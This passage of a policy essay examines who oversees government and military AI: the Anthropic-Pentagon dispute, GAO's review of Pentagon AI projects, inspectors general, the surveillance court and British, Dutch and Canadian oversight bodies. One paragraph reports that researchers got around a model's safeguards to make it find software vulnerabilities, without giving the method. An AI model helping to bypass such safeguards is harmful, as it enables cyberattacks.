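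The state can also threaten a company's other business. Rozenshtein cites reports that eight of the ten biggest US companies use Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth's order that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic therefore threatened far more revenue than the Pentagon agreement was worth. Judge Lin blocked the order, but the government soon showed that it had other ways to put pressure on the company.

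Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order to cut off foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

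The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said that dealing with Anthropic had created a lack of trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Dario Amodei had also resisted a request to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

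On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. The company then promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, lend staff to government testers, share threat intelligence before publishing it and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government research. Some of this continued work begun nearly two years earlier, and much of it is probably good for security. But Bove also points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry that the government could turn off its models at will.

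None of this shows that the Commerce Department acted because of the Pentagon dispute. Its officials may have been worried about hackers. OpenAI had no such dispute, yet it released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Whatever the government's motive, the episode showed how much power it had over a developer. If Anthropic had learned that same week that the Pentagon was breaking the ban on mass surveillance, going public would have meant accusing one department while another was deciding whether the company could sell its best product.

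The courts have given developers only partial protection. Lin's ruling protects a company from being punished for criticising the government. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that builds its judgment into the model can lose the government's business, no matter how good its reasons are.

The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, draws a different lesson from the February dispute. It argues that companies should have a larger role in governing AI, supported by laws that reward them for keeping safety standards and shield them from retaliation. Such laws would address some of a developer's fears, but they could not remove its desire for future government contracts.

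### Who oversees the developer?

The second premise is that an overseer must also answer to someone. If an audit office does bad work, the legislature can question its head and change its powers. Gantt argues that the public has no comparable power over Anthropic, and that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise the two limits. He notes that in 2026 the company loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained that the company no longer felt it made sense to make unilateral commitments with competitors "blazing ahead". Gantt expects a stock market listing to make costly limits even harder to keep, because directors owe duties to shareholders.

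His point about the shareholders is a little hasty. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (the "PBC" in its lawsuit titles), a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. The company's record is also mixed. It weakened its scaling policy under pressure from competitors but kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons under much heavier pressure from the government.

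Still, the public could not have made Anthropic keep either commitment. If the company had secretly excused a breach by the Pentagon, the people whose records the Pentagon had searched could not have appealed, and no committee would have had a regular chance to question the decision. Anthropic's board could replace Amodei for his handling of the matter, but it would be acting for the company's own interests and purposes. Congress could give the public more control by requiring developers to report breaches to it, but Congress would then be the overseer.

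### When the law sets no limit

The best reply on behalf of developers is that there may be no other oversight. The Internet Governance Project notes that US agencies can lawfully buy location data, browsing histories and financial records, then use AI to combine them into profiles of individuals. If Congress won't regulate this, a company that refuses to help may at least slow it down. Developers also learn of their products' failures first and can act on them within days. Castro argues more modestly that safeguards built into a model can be a backstop alongside audits and legal review, with the Pentagon keeping the final say over lawful use.

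Gantt answers that a limit set by a private company can be worse than none. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, he argues, nobody would have protested or held a hearing, and voters would have learned less about how the administration wanted to use military AI. People would have felt protected, and the pressure for a proper law would have faded. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when a Senate investigation led by Frank Church exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. The public was angry, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

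The idea that private limits give people a sense of safety, and so make legislation less likely, is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's limits for most of 2025 without much public attention, and Congress passed no law on the subject. But Congress also failed to restrict agencies' purchases of personal data, where no AI company's contract was reassuring anyone. Amazon announced its moratorium on police face recognition partly to give Congress time to act, and Congress still did nothing. Legislators seem quite capable of inaction even without private limits. And when Anthropic's limits came under threat, the dispute produced the public argument that Gantt wants, as he partly concedes when he calls the standoff "a spectacle".

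Gantt also uses Anthropic's own words against it, quoting its call in June for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was talking about the government's power to block unsafe models, and did not concede that only Congress should limit how the government uses them.

His argument about secrecy is stronger. Voters can't take account of limits they don't know about, and they may wrongly trust limits that nobody checks. Developers could reduce both dangers by publishing their terms with governments and saying plainly which ones they can't enforce. A cautious supplier that did this would seem to have little reason to drop its limits just because Congress might someday write better ones.

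However, this protection would be weak. A week before the deadline, Rozenshtein predicted that if Anthropic held firm, the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else", and OpenAI announced its deal as Anthropic's time ran out. OpenAI says its deal also has limits, but the Pentagon did not have to accept Anthropic's limits. Castro also sees a risk that other companies will learn from the episode and remove safeguards to stay eligible for government work. A supplier's refusal therefore only delays the government, perhaps by the six months the Pentagon allowed itself to replace Claude.

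Castro, Gantt and Rozenshtein all conclude that Congress should write the rules. Rozenshtein suggests it could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, state what companies must or must not build into them, and require public reports on their use. Such rules would apply to every supplier and survive a change of president. But all three focus mainly on who sets the limits, and someone also has to check whether agencies obey them. If Congress made it a crime to choose the names on the police agency's list by political party, the agency's managers could still leave their allies off it, and each case file would look as orderly as before.

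## Can the existing American oversight bodies do the job?

Even if a law made it a crime to select suspects by political party, someone outside the agency would have to notice when managers broke it. Five federal institutions are the most likely candidates for that job. Two of them specialise in surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears the government's requests to spy on people for intelligence purposes, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes.

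| Body | What it can do | Technical staff | Classified material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Subpoena people and records, withhold money, pass laws | Few | Members see it by virtue of their office; staff need clearances |
| GAO | Demand records, audit, make recommendations | Its own scientists and cybersecurity specialists | Cleared auditors, but weaker rights over intelligence work |
| Inspectors general | Audit and investigate their own agency, subpoena outsiders' records | Varies by office | Broad, but the defence secretary can block some inquiries |
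| Surveillance court | Approve, refuse or change surveillance | Legal staff; can call in technical experts | Whatever the government shows it |
| Privacy board | Review counterterrorism programmes and advise | A small staff | Broad access to agencies' records |

### Congress and its minority

Congress has more authority than any other body on the list, but normally only the majority can compel answers. On 21 September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that agencies seemed to be putting fast adoption of AI and "experimentation" ahead of "effective governance", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Few legislators were better placed to know, since the three were the senior Democrats on the Senate panels for the armed services, intelligence and defence spending. But they were in the minority,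 so they could write letters and ask difficult questions at hearings but usually couldn't issue a subpoena.

Members of both parties share this worry. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, complained at a May 2025 hearing that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". Still, Congress leaves most of its authority unused if the majority doesn't want a fight with the administration.

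Congress is also short of expertise. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed scientists to advise members, and a proposal to set up a new office for AI is under discussion. For now, Congress relies heavily on reports that it orders agencies to write. The 2026 defence act, for instance, requires a yearly report on how the Pentagon plans to unify its military datalinks (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The number of mandated reports grew from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, and the Pentagon now uses AI to draft some of them, according to Fortune (2026).

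That may be a sensible use of AI, since many of those reports probably go unread. But a committee that relies on them to oversee military AI is relying on the Pentagon's account of itself. A reporting duty also does little if nobody objects to a bad report. When Pete Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters about Anthropic without the explanation the law required, they did not ask for more.

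### What GAO can demand

GAO does much of the detailed checking that members of Congress have no time for. It has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue for them, though not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It is also better equipped technically than most of the other bodies. GAO (2026) describes an office that employs its own technology specialists and is building AI tools to find patterns that its analysts previously missed.

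GAO's position is less secure than its reputation suggests. Gene Dodaro, who had led GAO since 2008, finished his 15-year term as its permanent head in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown became acting head. Earlier that year, House appropriators had proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half. Congress did not enact the cut, but GAO's funding is in question every autumn, which gives it some reason to be careful about whom it offends.

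GAO can recommend changes to an agency but cannot order it to make them. GAO once recommended that the Pentagon review its AI strategy regularly, and closed the recommendation after the Pentagon set up an annual review in March 2024. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce, and made three recommendations about this. By September 2025, the Pentagon had given GAO no new information on them.

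Access is the harder problem, because auditors can't ask for the logs of a system that nobody has listed. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. GAO's auditors used these inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to show that the uses reported by 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. The Pentagon is exempt. Its AI office told GAO that it knew of 378 uses in February 2026, but the officials said the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

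### Ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026, is a rare outside look at AI projects inside the Pentagon. A Senate committee asked for it two years earlier. GAO examined how far the Pentagon was following its own "Responsible AI" policy, which is based on ethical principles adopted in 2020. A 2021 memo turned the principles into six tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work of applying them into 64 "lines of effort".

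As part of the review, GAO sent a survey to ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Navy, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. Some of the projects identify targets on the battlefield, and others process surveillance or help commanders make decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the answers that attracted most attention:

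- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said that the requirements for their project were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a team that has looked for risks and found some is doing its job. I would want to know more about the other four, whose offices had identified none. Perhaps nobody had looked, or perhaps their systems were harmless or had barely been started.

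The second figure may count projects with no mention of the tenets in their written requirements, rather than projects that broke them, because EconoTimes words the answer as "no requirements" matching the tenets. The tenets are also not binding in the way a regulation is. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ. She added that people building AI at the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps towards applying them.

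The third figure is the most relevant to outside oversight because continuous monitoring is one of the main ways an agency produces a record of what its system did. Seven officials said that someone would monitor the outputs, and those who answered "don't know" did not rule it out. But if nobody monitors or stores a targeting system's outputs, an inspector investigating a bad strike may have to rely solely on the memories of the people who were on duty.

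### What a survey of ten can show

GAO warned that the ten cases, under 3% of the 378 known uses, can't show how widely its findings apply. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from roughly 7% to 65% of all uses. So the survey can't support a claim such as "a third of Pentagon AI goes unmonitored".

At least three people whom the Pentagon put forward to answer for an AI project could not say whether anyone would monitor it. That can show that a problem exists, however the other projects are doing. Even one such case would justify a follow-up question if it involved a targeting system.

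The answers are also officials' descriptions of their own projects, so they may flatter the projects or be wrong. GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster in his January 2026 strategy. The case summaries include information up to March 2026, but the tallies do not. The projects may have improved since the survey, or the pressure to speed up may have made things worse.

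Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. But a committee set up in guidance may not have met. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps replied that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where the riskiest uses are likely to be. The Air Force replied that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. South Wales Police had the same difficulty with its face recognition software, but the US military has much more bargaining power than a police force and could insist on seeing more.

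### The Pentagon's own AI office

The review also covered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is supposed to implement the policy and had awarded Anthropic its $200 million agreement. The office has a Responsible AI Division, and a 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, which Czyz called "a very small number of folks", and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

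Another sign of neglect is that 29 of the 64 lines of effort from the 2022 plan were still unfinished in April 2026. The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the Pentagon are meant to share information, also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components said they ran into problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

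Even if the Pentagon filled all ten posts, the division wouldn't be an oversight body, because it belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews and its task is partly to get that work done faster. Officials told GAO that the division's job was "accelerating AI adoption by building trust" through testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". Filling the posts would probably still improve the Pentagon's AI projects, since project teams need someone to consult who knows how to test a model and what to monitor.

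The office has also lost independence within the Pentagon's hierarchy. When the Pentagon created it, the chief reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence, which was a change from earlier arrangements. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary at the time, said the change was meant to produce an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In August 2025 the Pentagon put the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who later negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo calling the company a risk. An employee of the division who thought the Pentagon was deploying a model too early would ultimately be complaining to an official in charge of deploying it.

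Hegseth can also change what "responsible" means. In his January strategy, he made rejecting suppliers' usage limits part of Responsible AI, so an internal reviewer who objected to removing such limits would contradict official policy.

Hegseth has a serious case for impatience. He has argued that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment", and a committee's delays can lead to deaths if an adversary fields a better system first. The Pentagon's 2022 plan offers a partial answer by treating Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption. Soldiers tend not to use systems they don't trust. Seven extra staff would also hardly slow a department of that size.

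The Pentagon agreed by email to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. According to KJZZ, it had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report, so its progress after a year will be a better test. The organisation around the division is still changing. In a release carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026), the Pentagon announced a "Super Intelligence Office" to put AI tools "in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale".

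### Human oversight in the purchasing rules

Auditing an agency is much easier if the agency wrote down in advance what it was supposed to do. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) looked for such instructions in the rules for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard process for buying custom software.

They invented two programmes and followed each through the planning stage. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each, they checked whether the rules gave the team guidance on five matters, including data rights, testing and human oversight, and marked that guidance as explicit, partial or absent. The flight planner served as a control, because equally vague guidance for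 both programmes would mean the vagueness had nothing to do with AI.

The rules were a reasonably good foundation for testing and for delivering software in stages. They were weaker on issues specific to AI, such as when to retrain a model whose performance has drifted. For example, Lugo and Davis marked the guidance on training data as only partial. It requires a team to protect its data and secure the rights to it, but doesn't specify how good the labels must be or how to record where the data came from.

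The study found that controls for human oversight exist but are scattered across supplemental documents and missing from the core steps that a programme team works through. A separate Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons does require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But a busy team could complete its main paperwork with little guidance on how to provide for this, and two teams could do so in very different ways.

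The study is limited because it is a desk exercise about imaginary programmes, it stops at the planning stage, and its ratings are judgement calls. It is also less relevant to general-purpose models such as Claude, which the Pentagon often gets through a commercial licence. But for a programme like the imaginary targeting system, it suggests that GAO might receive a "don't know" because the official may never have had to record the answer on a form.

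An operator's checks on an AI system can also leave evidence for public oversight. If the plan had to state who reviews each recommended target and how the system records that person's decision, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could later compare the records with the plan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows that its auditors can do this kind of work. They examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that the agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from those purchases.

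### The inspectors general

Inspectors general are the closest thing the United States has to overseers inside government agencies. They can obtain their own agency's records without a subpoena and can subpoena documents from outsiders, and no developer has comparable powers. If a contractor such as Palantir held the logs of a military AI system, the Pentagon's inspector general could subpoena them.

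In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General (2024) published an evaluation of how the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office governed itself and bought technology. Judging a targeting model would take different skills from reviewing management, but the Inspector General has a good start because it can hire specialists and interview operators within its own department.

The law leaves a large gap in oversight of the most sensitive military AI. The defence secretary may stop the inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry that involves operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets, if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. A secretary could therefore block an inquiry into an AI targeting system during a war, and Congress would know about the block but would not get a report on the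 system.

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. Congress had tightened the law in 2022 so that a president must give it 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump gave neither. Eight of those dismissed sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate them, partly because he could then have sent the notice, waited 30 days and dismissed them again.

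Her reasoning is hard to fault, but it shows how little the 2022 law protects inspectors general. The law requires a president to explain a dismissal but doesn't prevent it. Trump chose Platte Moring to replace Storch at the Pentagon. A president always picks the inspectors general, and many have been tough on the president who appointed them. Still, anyone who takes the job now knows that the previous holder was fired and that winning in court did not reverse the dismissal.

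The inspector general's office kept working. After reports that Hegseth had shared details of air strikes in Yemen on the messaging app Signal, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and its senior Democrat, Reed, asked the acting inspector general to investigate. His report, published in December 2025, found that Hegseth had broken Pentagon policy and created a risk to the operation. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. It is encouraging that the office publicly criticised its own boss while it had no permanent head. But it had an unusual advantage, because a journalist had been in the chat and had published the messages in a magazine. An inquiry into an AI system would rarely begin with the evidence already public.

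### A court that sees what the government shows it

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has the strongest power of prior approval in the American system. Congress created it in 1978, after the scandals the Church investigation uncovered. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts. One of them must approve before the government wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States.

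Under section 702, a later addition to the law, the judges approve procedures instead of individual targets. The procedures govern how the government collects the communications of foreigners abroad and how it searches what it collects, including messages those foreigners exchanged with Americans. This is the nearest existing model for supervising an AI system, because the court reviews the rules for a very large number of automated actions instead of each action.

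The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has helped expose serious abuse. A 2022 opinion, which the government released the following year, described FBI searches that broke the rules, including searches for people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's murder and a batch search on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. News reports put the number of improper searches at more than 278,000. Justice Department lawyers found these searches by auditing the FBI, then reported them to the court. This arrangement works only when the executive branch has honest auditors and good records.

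AI would also test the judges' expertise. A model with access to the collection might run thousands of searches to answer one request, and the judges would need to understand which of them the FBI was logging. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside experts, including technical ones, to help with such questions. These experts are useful, but one who advises on a single case has no standing right to visit the agency and watch the system run.

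The court's main weakness is its narrow jurisdiction. It has no authority over military targeting, benefit payments, ordinary policing or how an agency uses data it bought. An agency would not need this court's approval to search purchased records for people who attended a protest, although the search might reveal as much as some searches that do need approval.

### A privacy board without a quorum

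The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could examine some of what the surveillance court doesn't see. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, with up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. It may examine any counterterrorism programme, has access to classified records, and publishes what it can. It can't stop a programme, and its influence has come from reports that gave Congress and the public facts to argue about. In 2014, for instance, it concluded that the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had no sound legal basis, and Congress ended that programme the next year.

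The board was also becoming interested in AI, and in July 2024 it held a public forum on the use of AI in counterterrorism. One of its members was Edward Felten, a computer scientist from Princeton. Few oversight bodies have that kind of expertise among their leaders. Most are led by lawyers and have, at best, an engineer on staff.

In January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democratic members, including Felten, to resign, and dismissed them when they refused. One seat was already vacant, so only one member remained. The board needs three members for a quorum, and without a quorum it can't make formal decisions such as opening a new investigation. Felten and Travis LeBlanc sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful because a board meant to check the executive could not do so if the president could remove its members at will. The D.C. Circuit suspended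 his ruling that July while it considered the government's appeal.

The board belongs to the executive branch, and the government argues that, under the Constitution, voters hold that branch to account through the president. If officials whom the president can't dismiss are free to criticise national security programmes, it is fair to ask who is responsible for those officials. But if this argument succeeds, the president would control who sits on the board that reviews the president's own surveillance. The board would then need some other legal protection from the chain of command to meet the definition of an oversight body used so far.

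Of the three parts of the test, American oversight bodies are strongest on authority. They have less expertise, and their access gets worse as the work gets more secret. The dismissals showed that a body can lose its members faster than a court can decide whether the dismissals were lawful, a problem the test doesn't quite capture.

### Rules without inspectors

Congress could fix much of this, and it already legislates on AI. It usually does so through the National Defense Authorization Act, one of the few bills it passes nearly every year. The act for 2026 contained almost two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards for its own use of AI. One creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior Pentagon officials will make policy.

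These provisions mostly set rules, or require the Pentagon to write some, rather than giving anyone outside the agency a right of access to the system, its logs or its operators. Such rules govern what an agency may do, such as whether it may let a model select targets without a person. A steering committee of Pentagon officials may write excellent rules, but it gives outsiders no way to check whether anyone follows them.

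Reporting duties give Congress only partial oversight of autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees when it changes its directive on these weapons. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Both duties are useful because Congress might otherwise learn of a new weapon from the news. But the Pentagon writes both accounts, and the committees would still need GAO or the inspector general to check them independently.

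GAO's own request to Congress has a similar limit. GAO suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations, such as deciding which offices are responsible for which AI work and setting a timetable for identifying its AI staff. Those steps would make the Pentagon easier to audit, because auditors would know whom to ask, but they would not give auditors access to any more information.

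Senators proposed further legislation on military AI in May and June 2026, and the defence authorization bill for 2027 gave Congress another opportunity. Reed has called for "balanced oversight, standards, and rules of the road". Of these, standards and rules are easier to write, and they get most of the attention because they settle the questions Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about.

A ban on mass domestic surveillance, for example, would make the analyst's search for protesters plainly illegal, whichever company supplied the model. But the search would still be one line in a log on a Pentagon network, and the people it identified would not know about it. If Congress instead required the Pentagon to keep such logs and let GAO read them, an auditor might find the search within months. Without the ban, the auditor might have to report that the analyst had broken no law.

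## How do other democracies supervise government AI?

Some democracies already let outsiders approve secret surveillance or search an intelligence agency's computers, and in some respects they go further than the United States. Their governments designed these arrangements for wiretaps, hacking and benefits software, so none fits a general-purpose AI model exactly.

| Arrangement | When it acts | Can it stop the agency? | Main gap for AI |
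|---|---|---|---|
| British judicial commissioners | Before surveillance starts | Yes | They approve access to data, not each later use of a model |
| Dutch approval body (TIB) | Before hacking or wiretapping | Yes | The government is reducing its role |
| Dutch supervisor (CTIVD) | During and after operations | Only for some powers | It began mapping the use of AI only in 2025 |
| Canadian review agency (NSIRA) | Mostly afterwards | No | It can only recommend changes |
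| Canadian directive on automated decisions | Before a system goes live | Only through the government itself | It covers administrative decisions, not spying or war |
| EU fundamental rights authorities | Mostly once a system is in use | Not through their right to documents | National security is exempt, and key duties start late |

### British judges and their technical advisers

In Britain, a minister who wants to authorise the most intrusive surveillance, such as tapping a phone, needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge. The minister decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and the commissioner reviews that decision before the warrant takes effect. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to reconsider, but cannot overrule the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's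 decision. In an emergency, surveillance may start before this review, but a commissioner must then decide within three working days. A commissioner who refuses approval can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

The commissioner's office (IPCO) also inspects how agencies use their powers. Starmer (2025) told Parliament as prime minister that this oversight covers more than 600 public authorities. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) counts just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023. Most of these were for communications data, such as records of who called whom, and did not go to a judge.

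The judges refused few of the applications they did see. That could mean they approve almost anything, or that agencies don't submit weak requests because they expect a judge to read them. The refusal rate also doesn't capture all of the judges' influence, because they regularly ask for more information before deciding, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*.

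Few judges know how a machine learning model works, so the law that created the commissioners in 2016 also gave them a Technology Advisory Panel. According to Computer Weekly, its six experts, led by the computer scientist Muffy Calder, advise the commissioner and nine judicial commissioners. Their advice cannot constrain a judge's decision, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*. The panel has written a framework for judging whether a particular AI model is a proportionate way to achieve an operation's aims, but the framework does not replace the legal test (IPCO, 2025).

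This division of labour is sensible because the experts explain the technology and someone with a public mandate decides. It also gives the judges standing advisers, whereas the American surveillance court appoints experts for particular cases. But the panel has been very small. Its former chair, Bernard Silverman, wrote in the 2019 report that it had run on "around one person-year in total".

The British system also covers some searches that an American agency can make without anyone's approval. A British intelligence agency generally needs a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, to keep and examine a large dataset mostly about people of no interest to it, even if it obtained the data lawfully. Since 2024 a lighter procedure has applied to data that people have little expectation of keeping private. If the analyst looking for protesters worked for MI5, a commissioner would probably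 have had some say over the purchased records, but would not approve each question the analyst asked a model. These dataset rules do not apply to the police, so they would not cover the police agency with the list of names.

A judge who approves surveillance in advance also depends on what the agency says. In 2019 MI5, the domestic intelligence service, told the commissioner that it had kept surveillance material in a computer system with poor controls over copying and deletion. People inside MI5 had known of serious risks for years, while judges kept approving warrants in the belief that its safeguards worked. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance ruled that from late 2014 MI5 had broken the law on handling this material. MI5 might have admitted the problem sooner if inspectors had been able to examine its systems themselves.

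### Two Dutch watchdogs and a plan to merge them

The Netherlands splits prior approval and later supervision of intelligence operations between two bodies. Under a 2017 law, ministers must send their permission for hacks, wiretaps and certain other operations to a review committee, the TIB, before the work begins. The permission lapses if the TIB finds it unlawful. A separate commission, the CTIVD, supervises the civilian intelligence service (the AIVD) and its military counterpart (the MIVD) during and after their operations. This means the CTIVD does not have to investigate operations that it approved itself.

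The CTIVD has unusually good access. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), it can look directly into the services' systems, enter their premises, hire experts and question employees under oath, and employees have to answer. Its investigators often start by reading policies and messages in the systems, then ask staff to explain the findings. An investigator could use the same method to look for the instructions behind a list of names.

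But the CTIVD often cannot make the government accept its conclusions. From December 2023 it told the heads of the services that some of their arrangements for sharing data with private companies on cybersecurity had no proper legal basis. It told ministers the same in April 2024, but they thought the existing law was good enough, so in February 2025 the CTIVD took the matter to parliament. The services then worked on policy rules for these arrangements and promised them for early 2026.

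The commission also turned to AI fairly late. In September 2025 it announced an exploratory inquiry into how the two services use AI and automated data analysis. Although it has direct access to the services' computers, it first needed a general picture of these uses and their risks to citizens before deciding whether to investigate their legality.

The Netherlands has been moving from approval beforehand to supervision during an operation. Since July 2024, a temporary law has allowed the head of an intelligence service to approve a preliminary exploration of someone's computer system without the TIB's approval, in investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. In exchange, the CTIVD's judgement on that activity became binding. The CTIVD began preparing in 2023 but did not start this supervision until October 2025, which suggests that supervising hacking operations as they happen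 takes a lot of preparation.

In August 2026 the Dutch government opened a public consultation on a new law (Rijksoverheid, *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, 2026). The law would merge the TIB and CTIVD into one college with separate sections for approval, supervision and complaints. The draft, *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, also contains rules for what it calls "risk applications", which are automated tools whose results nobody can know before using them. Language models seem to fit, but the draft exempts tools commonly used in society, so an analyst's use of a popular chatbot might escape the rules.

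A tool that picks out people for a service to investigate always counts as a risk application, however common the technology. Before using the tool, the service would have to test its reliability, give users instructions and get the minister's written consent. The service would also have to keep records of the tool's use, and could not open an investigation based only on automated results. These rules would apply directly if an intelligence service ran the system that produces names.

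A significant weakness of the rules is that the minister approves the tool. The draft lets the college's approval section make binding decisions on a list of powers, including bulk interception, but not on risk applications. In urgent cases, the minister could consent orally and let the service skip the usual tests. The supervision section could still examine the tool later and would have direct access to the data.

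The Dutch government argues that checking every hack in advance takes time that the intelligence services often don't have. Its proposed oversight college could stop unlawful investigations, and a court would settle disputes over binding judgements, according to Blik op Nieuws' *AIVD en MIVD krijgen met nieuwe dreigingsgerichte wet meer bevoegdheden*. Bert Hubert, a former overseer, doubts that the services need more leeway. In EenVandaag's *Nieuwe spionagewet*, he points out that they already get permission for 98% of their requests to hack or wiretap. His figure shows that reviewers rarely refuse requests, but it doesn't measure how long approval takes, which is the government's complaint.

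In September 2026 the two existing watchdogs, CTIVD (2026) and the TIB, also objected to the bill, calling it unbalanced because it extends the services' powers and reduces the safeguards. Their concerns included AI, bulk data and weaker oversight, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026). Supervision during an operation could suit AI better than prior approval, since a model may behave in ways nobody foresaw when a minister gave approval. But it works only if the supervisors have enough people to keep watching, and the draft bill gives the supervision section two members, supported by the college's staff.

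### Canada's review agency and its questionnaire

Canada reviews secret national security work separately from ordinary administrative decisions. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which began work in 2019, reviews the secret work. It can examine the national security activities of any federal department and has a legal right to see their records, except cabinet secrets. The bodies it replaced could each look at only one agency. The wider remit is useful for overseeing AI because one department may collect the data, another run the model, and a third act on the answer.

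Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) cannot order a department to stop an activity. It reports to ministers and publishes what it can, and the government decides whether to follow its recommendations. NSIRA has access to the records of Canada's electronic spy agency, but in its early years it complained that it could not search them independently and had to rely on the spy agency to find the right ones.

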